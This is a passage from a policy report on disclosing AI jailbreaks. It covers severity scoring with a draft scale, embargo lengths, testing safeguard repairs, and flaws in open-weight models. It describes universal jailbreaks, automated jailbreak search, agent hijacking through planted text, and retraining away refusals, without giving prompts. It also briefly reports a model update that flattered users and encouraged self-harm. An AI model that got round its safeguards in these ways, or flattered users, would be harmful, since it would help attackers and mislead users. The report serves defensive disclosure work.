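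The 2020 paper used CVSS to score the classifier weakness. An attack could work over a network and run automatically, with no account and no mistake by a user. It could also affect systems beyond the model, such as a car that relied on it. The paper rated the damage to integrity as high, and the damage to availability as high too, because the car might crash. The score came to 10.0, the maximum, even with no loss of confidentiality. The paper suggests that the problem lies with CVSS, because scorers must assume a reasonable worst case, and an algorithm has so many uses that somebody can nearly always think of a terrible one.

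A jailbreak can have the opposite problem. Suppose one gets weapons advice from a public chatbot. It leaks no secrets, alters no data and leaves the service running, so all three kinds of damage are "none" and the formula gives 0, however easy the attack is. A reviewer who counted the bypassed safeguard as a complete loss of integrity would get 7.5 instead. Both scores would be the same if the chatbot had produced insults, because CVSS measures harm to computer systems and the people at risk are outside those systems.

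### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic proposed an alternative, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in mid-2026, after its dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modeled on CVSS, and Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it with Anthropic. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

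The scale has five levels, CJS-0 to CJS-4. CJS-0 is for informational findings, and the other four levels are low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | No gain | Expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts, with severe consequences |
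| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the method works on | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the method into an attack | A lot of skilled work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

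Scorers assess capability gain first, and if there is none, they stop and assign CJS-0. This makes sense for Fable 5, whose filters deliberately block some requests that Anthropic doesn't consider dangerous, including harmless ones and ones for help that other models already give, to make sure of catching the harmful ones. A jailbreak that unlocked only those extra requests would bypass a safeguard without helping an attacker. Unreliable output also lowers the score, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the few correct answers hasn't gained much.

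If there is some gain, the reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. The reviewer can then use judgment to raise that level, but never to lower it. The reviewer may raise it if the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous result, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. The reviewer may also raise it if the developer has no repair in sight or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

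### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, which is a component of much Java software. In its example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw at different times. In December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would be severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing. Log4Shell's own CVSS base score has stayed at 10.0 because it describes the flaw, not what an attacker gains from help in finding it.

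Measuring a jailbreak against what attackers already have prevents alarm over one that reveals only what any search engine would. But this baseline changes over time, so a CJS level means little without a date, and reviewers have to agree on what the baseline includes. The draft's examples are scanners, public attack tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could include other companies' models.

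Scoring a flaw by how much it adds to attackers' existing capabilities could understate the severity of transferable flaws. Suppose one jailbreak works on two equally capable models from different developers. If each developer counts the other's jailbroken model as something attackers already have, both can score the capability gain as zero, and neither has a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Yet if both blocked the jailbreak, attackers would lose the capability. Reviewers could avoid this scoring error by assuming that the safeguards on other closed models work, unless those models already give the same help without a jailbreak. They would have to treat open-weight models as having no safeguards.

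### Publication changes the score

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score even if the model hasn't changed. A method that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores 0 for discoverability, but it gets full marks once it is public. If full marks are 4 and the other three axes add up to 8, the total rises from 8 during the embargo to 12 on publication, which may move the jailbreak up a severity level.

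A severity score that rises when a jailbreak method is published is accurate, since more people can then use the method, but it could mislead a developer that uses current scores to decide what to repair. A jailbreak due to be published on day 60 might seem moderately urgent for 59 days and then critical. It would be better to calculate a second score for the planned publication date and use that to prioritize repairs. The second score also allows for the possibility that somebody else finds the method, which a score of 0 for secrecy ignores.

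A developer could also cite the expected rise in a jailbreak's severity score as a reason to delay publication. That is reasonable while the developer is still working on a repair. Once the repair works, the jailbreak is no longer useful to attackers, so publishing it shouldn't raise the score. Before then, publishing only a general description, without the prompts, should raise the score less than publishing everything.

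### Developers grading themselves

Developers would be grading their own failures on this scale, and they would have a reason to underrate them, since a critical rating could bring a government order as well as bad publicity. The ban on lowering a level provides some protection, because an executive can't change a rating from critical to high once the total has been calculated.

The ban applies only after somebody has scored the axes, and scoring them requires most of the judgment. A developer that wants a low result can decide that existing tools would have done nearly as well. If it scores the capability gain as zero, the other three axes no longer affect the result. Software vendors have the same temptation with CVSS, but outsiders can often test the product and recalculate the score. With a jailbreak, outsiders may not have the prompts, the outputs or access to the version that failed.

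Participation by Amazon, Microsoft and Google helps a little because competitors have no reason to flatter Anthropic, but they share its interest in a scale that isn't too harsh on AI companies. A better safeguard would be to have the finder score the jailbreak independently and publish both sets of scores in the advisory, with an outside specialist settling large differences. Several reviewers should also score the same jailbreaks separately before anyone relies on the scale. If one reviewer's "medium" is often another's "critical", a government and a developer who use the same words will still misunderstand each other.

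### Biological and chemical risks

Anthropic's scale would need substantial changes before it could grade a jailbreak that helps with biological or chemical weapons. Reviewers can test a cyberattack fairly easily by running the model's output against a practice network. But nobody should make a weapon to check a model's instructions, so reviewers would have to rely on specialists' judgment of the answers and on safer substitute tasks. Their scores would therefore be less certain and should come with a range.

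Breadth would need a different meaning for weapons. In the cyber scale, a method scores higher if it works on many kinds of target, but for a weapon it may matter more whether the method helps with every stage of one project, from planning to use. A jailbreak that gives complete help with a single agent could be worse than one that gives partial help with twenty. The draft notes that a broad technique is more likely to cover all the steps of an attack, but it doesn't score completeness separately.

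A score for ease of weaponization would have to account for the physical work of making a weapon. Someone with a correct protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, whereas someone with a working cyberattack can often launch it from the same computer. Those barriers lower the risk from a novice more than the risk from a trained chemist, so a single score for both could mislead.

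The scale would also need to account for how severe and how lasting the harm could be. A low chance of mass casualties may deserve a higher level than a near certainty of moderate damage. Explaining a score could also be dangerous if readers could learn from the explanation which parts of an answer were correct. The public version might have to give only the level, the date and the reviewers' names, with the reasoning available to governments and specialists they trust.

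## Setting an embargo for a closed model

Once an evaluator has reported a jailbreak, the evaluator and the developer have to agree on how long to keep it private. An embargo that is too short lets people use the method before the developer has blocked it, while one that is too long gives the developer little reason to hurry and more time for somebody else to find the same method. Software security has several standard embargo lengths, but the developer of a closed model can often make repairs much faster than an ordinary software company, so it helps to know why each length was chosen before borrowing one.

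### Where the software deadlines came from

A fixed deadline stops the vendor from deciding alone when the public hears about a flaw. CERT/CC (2000) adopted a 45-day deadline, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses it. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It publishes sooner if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires changing a standard or the core of an operating system. The Reloader case took about seven months.

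Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline after its researchers had let vendors set the date for more than a decade. In that period, many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Under the current policy, if the vendor releases a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. A vendor whose patch is nearly ready can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days.

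By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a patch, so vendors had met the deadline 95.5% of the time. Project Zero credits the deadline for this rate, and says one vendor now responds 40% faster. But it understands that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other finders reported.

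Google Project Zero changed its policy that month but kept its 90-day deadline. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now announces the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that companies that build on somebody else's component often take a long time to pass on its fixes, and an early notice lets them prepare. On November 3, 2026, the team's tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 reports from that year as resolved, half of them within 42 days. Six others had passed the deadline without a fix, including five about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

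A private mailing list for the organizations that package and distribute Linux allows much less time. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days and recommends less than 7. Fourteen days can be enough because Openwall encourages finders to report to the software's developers first, so that a fix is ready for the distributors. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, start counting their own limit once they have a fix, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*.

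| Who sets the limit | Usual limit | When the clock starts | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First report | Earlier for attacks or grave threats, later for hard changes |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, then up to 30 for users to install a fix | Report to the vendor | 14 more days if a patch is close, 7 in total if attackers use the flaw |
| Linux distributors' list | 14 days | Message to the list | None |
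| Linux kernel security team | 7 days | A fix is ready | 14 days for critical bugs |

The four limits therefore cover different work. Project Zero's 90 days cover diagnosis, repair and testing, while the kernel team's 7 days cover only the release. Transluce's 60-day limit for AI models starts when Transluce notifies the developer, so it is comparable to the limits in the first two rows.

### Has AI made embargoes pointless?

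An embargo only works while few people know about the flaw. In April 2026, people on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, began debating whether this was still realistic. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a flood of reports from people using language models to search code. Stanley, who helps lead the handling of vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in private.

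Clemens Lang, a maintainer, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while they were still under embargo. Greg KH (2026), a kernel developer, replied that the kernel team saw duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix. Tarreau (2026) argued that embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the problem while developers wait. Tarreau also argued that a determined person could find the same flaws by running a small model several times.

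Secrecy was also slowing the work. Stanley wrote that coordinators with too many private reports were accidentally breaking embargoes, and that developers were using public AI services to help fix flaws that were still secret. If reports were public from the start, more people could help. Bachmeyer (2026) added that the extra effort of working under an embargo can delay the patch.

In May the kernel developers turned this view into a rule. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* credits Tarreau with writing it. Anyone who finds a kernel bug with AI assistance must treat it as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. But the finder should not publish the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the bug. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that the maintainers of three DNS server programs, which translate website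 names into network addresses, also seemed to agree with Stanley.

Dahlman (2026), by contrast, argued that AI has made flaws easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, so dropping embargoes would create more emergencies for the same overworked developers. Dahlman also thought it mattered whether someone had found the flaw with a small model on a home computer or by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing. Some of Stanley's colleagues similarly argued that anyone can find any flaw given enough time and money. They were less worried about leaks through AI services, since new data took around six months to reach the models.

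ROI AI (2026), a vendor, objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It later complained that OpenStack had made one of its reports public, and wrote that it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. A vendor has its own interests, but other finders may feel the same way, and a project that loses reports is worse off than one that handles them slowly. Ruano Rincón (2026) quoted Yves-Alexis Perez, who worried that Tarreau's habit of fixing flaws quietly may leave distributors and users unaware that an update matters for security.

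The maintainers' experience is good evidence that flaws can be rediscovered quickly. But Lang and Greg KH gave no counts, so it is unclear what share of flaws are rediscovered. Stanley didn't abandon embargoes, but planned to remind colleagues to avoid them unless necessary.

Some of this also applies to jailbreaks, because AI can search for them as it does for software bugs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers built a system that automatically turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Other people could build a similar system.

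The case for immediate publication is much weaker for a closed model. Outsiders can help fix open-source code because they can read and change it, but only the developer can change a closed model's safeguards. Installing a fix also doesn't reveal the flaw, because attackers can't download a new filter from Anthropic's servers and study it as they would a software patch. The developer therefore has no reason to hold back a working fix until the publication date.

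Publishing an unrepaired jailbreak is also more dangerous than publishing most unrepaired software flaws, because attackers may be able to use the prompt without further work. Project Zero argues that publishing a software flaw after a vendor misses the deadline gives attackers little help, because a report usually covers one part of an attack and the rest takes a lot of skilled work.

### How developers repair a closed model

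The quickest fix is often to update a filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. The developer collects examples of the new method, trains the filter to recognize them and installs it, without changing the model. If the method has a distinctive feature, a simple rule may block it for a few days while the developer trains a better filter.

New refusal training changes the model's own behavior, so the model can still refuse a disguised request that gets past the filter. This fix takes longer because the developer has to train the model, check that it hasn't become worse at anything else and release it again. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a time for this in its account of working with government testers, but it probably takes at least a few weeks in most cases.

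Account controls target the user instead. A developer can quickly suspend anyone who keeps triggering its monitors. Suspension is most useful against methods that take many attempts to develop, and less useful against someone who has copied a finished prompt and needs to use it only once.

As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model or one feature, such as web browsing. This can take effect within hours if the developer controls every service that offers the model, but it also stops all legitimate uses. Users lost access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, and restoring access involved a filter update.

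Filters also sometimes block harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, guard mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%.

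The next version examined each answer together with the request that produced it. This made disguised answers easier to spot and cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic then added a first check that needs little computing. It uses the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger filter. The complete system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use and increased computing by about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic's researchers, reports over 1,700 hours of attacks on this system. No attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

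Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.05% of them turns away 5,000. If the developer rushes out a cruder filter that wrongly refuses another 0.38%, it will turn away 38,000 more each day, or about half a million over two weeks. That may be justified to block help with a biological weapon, but not to block facts in a pharmacology textbook. The refusals would mostly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as biologists and security staff.

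Exemptions can reduce this problem. Anthropic lets some users use models without these filters, and in *GPT-5.5*, its safety document for that model, OpenAI invites security professionals to apply for versions with fewer safeguards. A developer can also replace an emergency filter with a more precise one later. An embargo should leave time for this replacement, even if the danger from the reported method has already fallen sharply.

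### Repair times on record

The best documented quick repair followed a July 2025 test in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with a hijack of the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

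This case was unusually favorable for a fast repair because the attack depended partly on conventional software flaws, which OpenAI could correct directly, and CAISI was already working with the company. A universal jailbreak has no equivalent faulty code to correct, so although a developer can make a repair in one business day in a good case, that is too short for a standard deadline.

From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI prototype safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tested them again.

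AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, for example where harmful content could pass through unchecked. Others led it to enforce its policies better or train its filters further. OpenAI doesn't say how long each fix took, but the weekly rhythm suggests that a useful round of changes can be made within days or weeks. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who set off that many warnings would probably have been banned.

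Anthropic's work with both institutes shows how much repairs can vary in size. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses that let misleading text fool the filters. For a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, it decided that blocking the one method wasn't enough and restructured its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say how long either repair took, but a restructuring will nearly always take longer than a patch. An evaluator who insists on the same deadline for both may get a patch for a flaw that needs a restructuring.

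The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, both refer readers to the companies' accounts, so the repairs probably happened as described. Neither source gives its own repair times.

In a later case, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, which worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI may well have repaired the flaw. Still, if an embargo had ended when OpenAI announced a repair, no one outside the company would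 have known whether the repair worked.

### Checking the repair

The evaluator can start by repeating the original attack many times. If n independent tries all fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack's true success rate, p, is about 3/n. This limit comes from setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%. So 300 failures without a success support a rate below about 1%, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%.

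The calculation applies only to the variants that the evaluator tried, in the proportions tried. Suppose the 300 tries consist of 30 wordings with ten tries each. The average success rate is probably below 1%, but each wording has failed only ten times, so its own success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. An attacker needs only one wording that works, so the evaluator should run the most promising variants many more times and include some that the developer has never seen.

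It is also hard to make repeated tests independent. A filter may return the same result every time for the same text, in which case 300 identical prompts provide little more evidence than one. The developer may also have flagged the evaluator's account after the first report, causing the service to refuse requests it would answer for other users. The evaluator can ask for a second account with ordinary settings and send a few harmless requests between attacks to check that the account still works normally.

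Testing a repair against new variants of the jailbreak matters more than repeating the same tests. One reasonable check is to spend at least as long trying to get around the repair as it took to find the original jailbreak. For AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, this would mean another six hours, ideally with an automated search as well. If the evaluators find a similar jailbreak that works, the method is still usable and the developer has only blocked one example of it. If they find none, the repair has passed a test that at least resembles what an attacker would do.

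Testing the repair also means checking what it blocks by mistake, which is mainly the developer's job. Even if an evaluator sends 300 harmless requests and the model answers all of them, the true rate of wrong refusals could be almost 1%, about twenty times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured. Only the developer has enough real traffic to notice a change that small.

All these tests should use the version that customers get. The evaluator should also run a smaller test just before publication, because a later update could undo the fix.

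### What happens if someone else finds it

Rediscovery is a reason to repair a flaw quickly, and we can use a simple model to estimate how much difference a few weeks could make. If k people search independently and each has a chance r of finding the flaw on any given day, the chance that at least one finds it within t days is 1 − (1 − r)^(kt). The table uses r = 1%.

| Days until the repair | One searcher | Five equally active searchers |
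| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 14 | 13% | 51% |
| 45 | 36% | 90% |
| 90 | 60% | 99% |

The 1% and the five searchers are invented. Google Project Zero believes attackers find the flaws it has reported often enough to justify a deadline, but says it can't know for certain when this has happened. For jailbreaks, developers could replace the invented numbers with estimates based on when different people reported the same method to their bounty programs. They could also search old conversations for signs that someone used a method before it was first reported. To estimate k, they would need to know roughly how many people were looking, and how hard.

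AISI's six hours can't go directly into the formula, because that is how long a skilled team took to find some universal jailbreak, whereas r is the chance of finding one particular jailbreak. If a model has hundreds, two teams may each find one within a day but rarely find the same one. Fixing one jailbreak also improves safety less in that case, since an attacker can look for another.

The rate probably also changes over time. Many people attack a new model in its first week, and they usually find simple methods before obscure ones. A jailbreak found with a quick automated search should have a higher rate than one that took a specialist months to find.

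Most people who rediscover a flaw are not attackers. If one in ten discoveries is made by someone who would misuse it, the chance of a malicious rediscovery by five searchers in 14 days falls from 51% to about 7%. Publishing the prompt on the first day would give it to every interested attacker. Under these assumptions, the risk of rediscovery justifies an emergency filter but not early publication of a working method. If the developer blocks the method on day 2 instead of day 14, the chance that anyone finds it while it still works drops from about half to 10%.

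### A shorter default, and publication in stages

For a universal jailbreak of a closed model, 14 days is a sensible default. That is enough time for an emergency filter and about two rounds of testing at the pace AISI and OpenAI managed in 2025, and to find out whether the developer will engage. The security firm RCE Security starts with a 14-day deadline because, according to its *Disclosure Policy*, 95% of vendors that hadn't replied by then never did. The firm extends the deadline to 45 days for vendors that reply and give sound reasons.

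A 14-day deadline is too short for retraining, so the evaluator should extend it when the developer can show progress, such as an interim filter, a fall in the success rate from 12 in 40 to 1 in 40, or a date for the next test. "We are looking into it" wouldn't be enough. With such evidence, 45 days seems reasonable, and restructuring the safeguards could justify more. The reported method would then already be blocked for most of the extra time. Once the repair has passed its tests, the evaluator doesn't need to add Project Zero's 30 days for installation, because customers have nothing to install. If other companies host the model, or the jailbreak also works on competitors' models, the embargo may have to last until those companies have acted too.

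Evidence of misuse should bring the disclosure date forward, as it does at CERT/CC and Project Zero. The developer usually sees this evidence first, in conversations that nobody else can read, and it may not want to look if finding misuse means earlier publicity. An embargo agreement should therefore require the developer to search for the method and to tell the evaluator promptly if other people are using it. The evaluator can watch public forums for signs of misuse.

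The evaluator should decide what to release early based on who can use it. Someone running a faulty program can switch it off after a warning, but an ordinary chatbot user can only try a jailbreak prompt. Companies that have built products on the model can add their own checks or suspend a feature. To do this, they need to know which service is affected and roughly what the jailbreak unlocks. An early warning could include those details and leave out the method.

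The same reasoning favors publishing in stages even when nothing goes wrong. The first stage could be a notice like Project Zero's, listing the developer, the product, the report date and the deadline. Project Zero argues that such notices don't help attackers because everybody knows that complex software has flaws. This is mostly true of jailbreaks as well. But if a model's safeguards have held for months, people who hear that someone has beaten them learn that it is worth trying. For weapons-related jailbreaks, the notice should wait until the developer has an interim filter in place.

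Once the repair has passed its tests, the second stage would describe the type of attack in general terms and give its success rates before and after the repair. If the deadline passes without a repair, the evaluator can still publish the history of the case, the severity and the success rate while keeping the method private. This puts less pressure on the developer than Project Zero's full publication, but the embarrassment would still matter because customers and regulators would learn that the developer had missed the deadline.

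The evaluator would publish technical details last. The Linux distributors' list separates these details from the main announcement and encourages finders to publish working attack code 1 to 30 days later, depending on how long others would need to write their own. For a jailbreak, the evaluator could give the prompts to vetted researchers first and publish them only if they no longer work. Answers that would help someone build a weapon should stay private permanently. Before releasing any prompt, the evaluator should test it on the main open-weight models, because a method that a closed model now blocks may still work on copies of open-weight models, which no developer can repair.

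## Handling flaws in open-weight models

A disclosure embargo can give the developer of a closed model time to fix a flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people already have, so waiting 14 or 45 days to disclose a flaw may achieve very little.

### Why the usual bargain fails

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares what OpenAI could do about flaws in a closed model and in an open-weight one. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. After outside evaluators identified the problem, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from the model repository Hugging Face.

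The safeguards in downloaded copies of a model may not last. A company that trains its copy on harmless documents may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Others disable the safeguards deliberately, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models altered in this way.

Altered versions can also inherit a flaw from the original. For example, a clinic might use a chatbot that a medical software company built on another firm's version of Qwen. If an evaluator finds a flaw in Qwen, the chatbot may have it too, but the clinic's staff may not realize that a warning about Qwen concerns them. Researchers have developed ways to work out a model's ancestry from its weights. These could help a coordinator find affected descendants, but only among models whose weights it can obtain.

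### How long built-in safeguards last

Developers would have less to repair after release if they could build in safeguards that survived further training. Many researchers are trying to do this, but independent tests have mostly been discouraging. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 recent defenses and tested six of them on four open-weight models. In all 72 attempts to wear the defenses down with continued training, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the harshest test of Llama 3.1, all six defended versions ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

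The defenses helped in some cases. One of them kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only by becoming less capable, which made it less useful to an attacker. The four models had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, so the figures may not apply to much larger ones. But a developer that advertises a safeguard as tamper-resistant should say how much tampering it has resisted. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

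A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way withstood more adversarial training than earlier studies had tried. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works better for whole areas of science than for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It is also unclear whether a developer can remove offensive hacking skills without losing the defensive ones. A model trained without material on a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or paper containing the answers.

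Given these results, a report to the developer may lead to a safer next model, but it won't make the current one safer. If an evaluator finds a way past a model's refusals, a better-trained successor may resist that method, but anyone with the successor's weights can still train its refusals away. If the model has learned something dangerous, the developer can leave that material out of the next model's training data.

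### Who can still act

The developer isn't the only one that can reduce the danger, and it may not even be the most useful one to tell.

| Who | What they can do | What they can't reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Warn users, publish a filter, correct the next release | Copies people already have |
| Hosts | Add a filter, suspend abusive accounts, stop offering the model | Other hosts and private copies |
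| Repositories | Put a warning on the model's page, remove the model or its harmful variants | Earlier downloads and other sites |
| Businesses running the model | Add their own checks, restrict what it may do, switch to another model | Everyone else's copies |
| Defenders of the likely target | Patch the software or tighten the controls an attacker would face | Weaknesses with no quick defense |

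Hosts can act fastest because they control the model their own customers use, much as the developer of a closed model does. But they may lack the developer's expertise, so a warning is more useful if it comes with a tested filter or enough examples to train one. A developer in China may have to pass a report on to its government, so an evaluator should find out whether it must before sending one.

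Repositories have less control over how people use a model, but they can make it harder to find. They can also put a warning on the model's page, which many people see before downloading the model. Removing every bad variant is harder. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites host so many models that they can struggle to identify those that break their rules. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosts and repositories are the closest equivalent for distributing warnings.

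Evaluators can easily overlook the people who defend a model's likely targets. Suppose an open-weight model can break into a program that hospitals use for patient records. Nobody can remove that ability from every copy of the model, but the evaluator can report the program's flaws to its vendor in the ordinary way. Once a hospital installs the patch, no copy of the model, even an altered one, can exploit those flaws there. The embargo should then depend on how long the vendor needs to fix the flaws. This approach is harder in biology, where there may be no single program to patch and a new defense may take years.

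### If 70% of use runs through hosts that add a filter

The share of a model's use that a response covers is an unreliable measure of how much the response reduces risk. Suppose 70% of the use of an open-weight model runs through hosts, and all of them install a filter against a newly reported jailbreak. The other 30% runs on private copies without the filter. The risk falls by 70% only if people who misuse the model are split between hosts and private copies in the same way as everyone else, the filter catches every attempt, and anyone it stops gives up.

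The fall in successful misuse is h × c × (1 − m), where h is the share of misuse that runs through the filtered hosts, c is the share of those attempts that the filter catches, and m is the share of blocked users who move to an unfiltered copy and succeed there. The table assumes the filter catches 90% of attempts.

| Misuse on filtered hosts | Blocked users who move | Fall in successful misuse |
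| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | None | 63% |
| 70% | Half | About 32% |
| 70% | All | 0% |
| 20% | Half | 9% |

The last row may be the most realistic for serious attackers. A host can keep records and suspend accounts, so someone planning a crime has a reason to use a private copy from the start. Switching to a private copy also takes some skill, and money for the hardware a large model needs. The filter is therefore more likely to stop a curious teenager than an organized group. If organized groups would do most of the damage, expected harm falls by an even smaller percentage than the number of successful attempts.

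If one host refuses to add the filter, an attacker can move much more easily, because they only have to open an account there. So it matters whether every host with a capable version takes part, as well as how much of the traffic the participating hosts carry. A coordinator that reaches hosts with 70% of the traffic should still try to reach the small ones, unless it suspects they would leak the report or welcome the abuse.

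The 70% figure is more useful when the user is the victim. People don't seek out a copy that flatters them into a bad investment, so a fix at the hosts would protect roughly the share of users that the hosts serve. The same applies when an attacker hijacks a company's AI agent by planting text for it to read. The attacker can't choose which copy the company runs, so a filter on that copy helps even if thousands of unfiltered copies exist elsewhere.

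### The MIFARE Classic card

Researchers have faced unpatchable flaws before, such as a weakness in image classifiers. Hardware flaws are closer precedents, because a manufacturer can't remotely replace the chips in cards and car keys that people already carry.

MIFARE Classic, a contactless chip from the Dutch company NXP, was used in building passes and transit cards, including London's Oyster card. About a billion cards had been sold by March 2008, according to Radboud University Nijmegen's *Ontmanteling contactloze chipkaart* (2008). That month, a university team led by Bart Jacobs showed that it could recover the secret keys that protected the cards. The German researchers Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz had already pointed to weaknesses in the chip.

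The university immediately told the Dutch government and NXP in confidence. Within days it announced that the flaw existed, but it held back the details until a conference in October. It sent NXP the paper in June. In July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop publication, and the court refused on July 18. According to Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), the judge found that the university had acted with due care and that society needed to hear about a product's shortcomings to act against the risks.

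NXP argued that publication would cause considerable damage by helping people break into buildings and travel for free. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008), the court answered that any damage would come from NXP's production of a deficient chip. The court also held that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because NXP had not convincingly shown the pressing social need that a ban required.

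The seven months between discovery and publication were too short to replace the cards. NXP said changing systems would take some users months and others years. But the wait gave operators time to plan other measures, such as extra guards or more checks in their computer systems. Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008) also lists a separate paper by the researchers on countermeasures for organizations that had to keep the cards.

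Publication didn't get rid of the cards either. Eight years later, *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards Extended* (Meijer, 2016) described MIFARE Classic as still the most widely deployed contactless smartcard in the world. This counts against the idea that publicity soon forces everyone to replace a bad product. But it also suggests that a longer embargo would have achieved little, since another year of secrecy would hardly have been enough for operators who were still using the cards in 2016.

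### The Megamos Crypto car key

Five years after the Dutch ruling, an English court reached the opposite result in a similar case. Megamos Crypto is a chip in car keys that the car checks before its engine will start. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege studied it after police told them that cars were disappearing without explanation. They found three ways to defeat it and told the chip's Swiss maker, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012. They planned to publish the following August, giving the company nine months' notice. Communications of the ACM (2013) put the usual notice period for hardware flaws at six months.

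EM was the right company to warn, but Volkswagen needed the warning too. Thales, a French company, had designed the algorithm and licensed it to EM. EM sold the chips to Delphi, which built them into anti-theft systems for Volkswagen and other carmakers. Volkswagen learned about the planned paper only on May 23, 2013, six months after EM and less than three months before the conference. Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham in February, so Volkswagen could sue in England.

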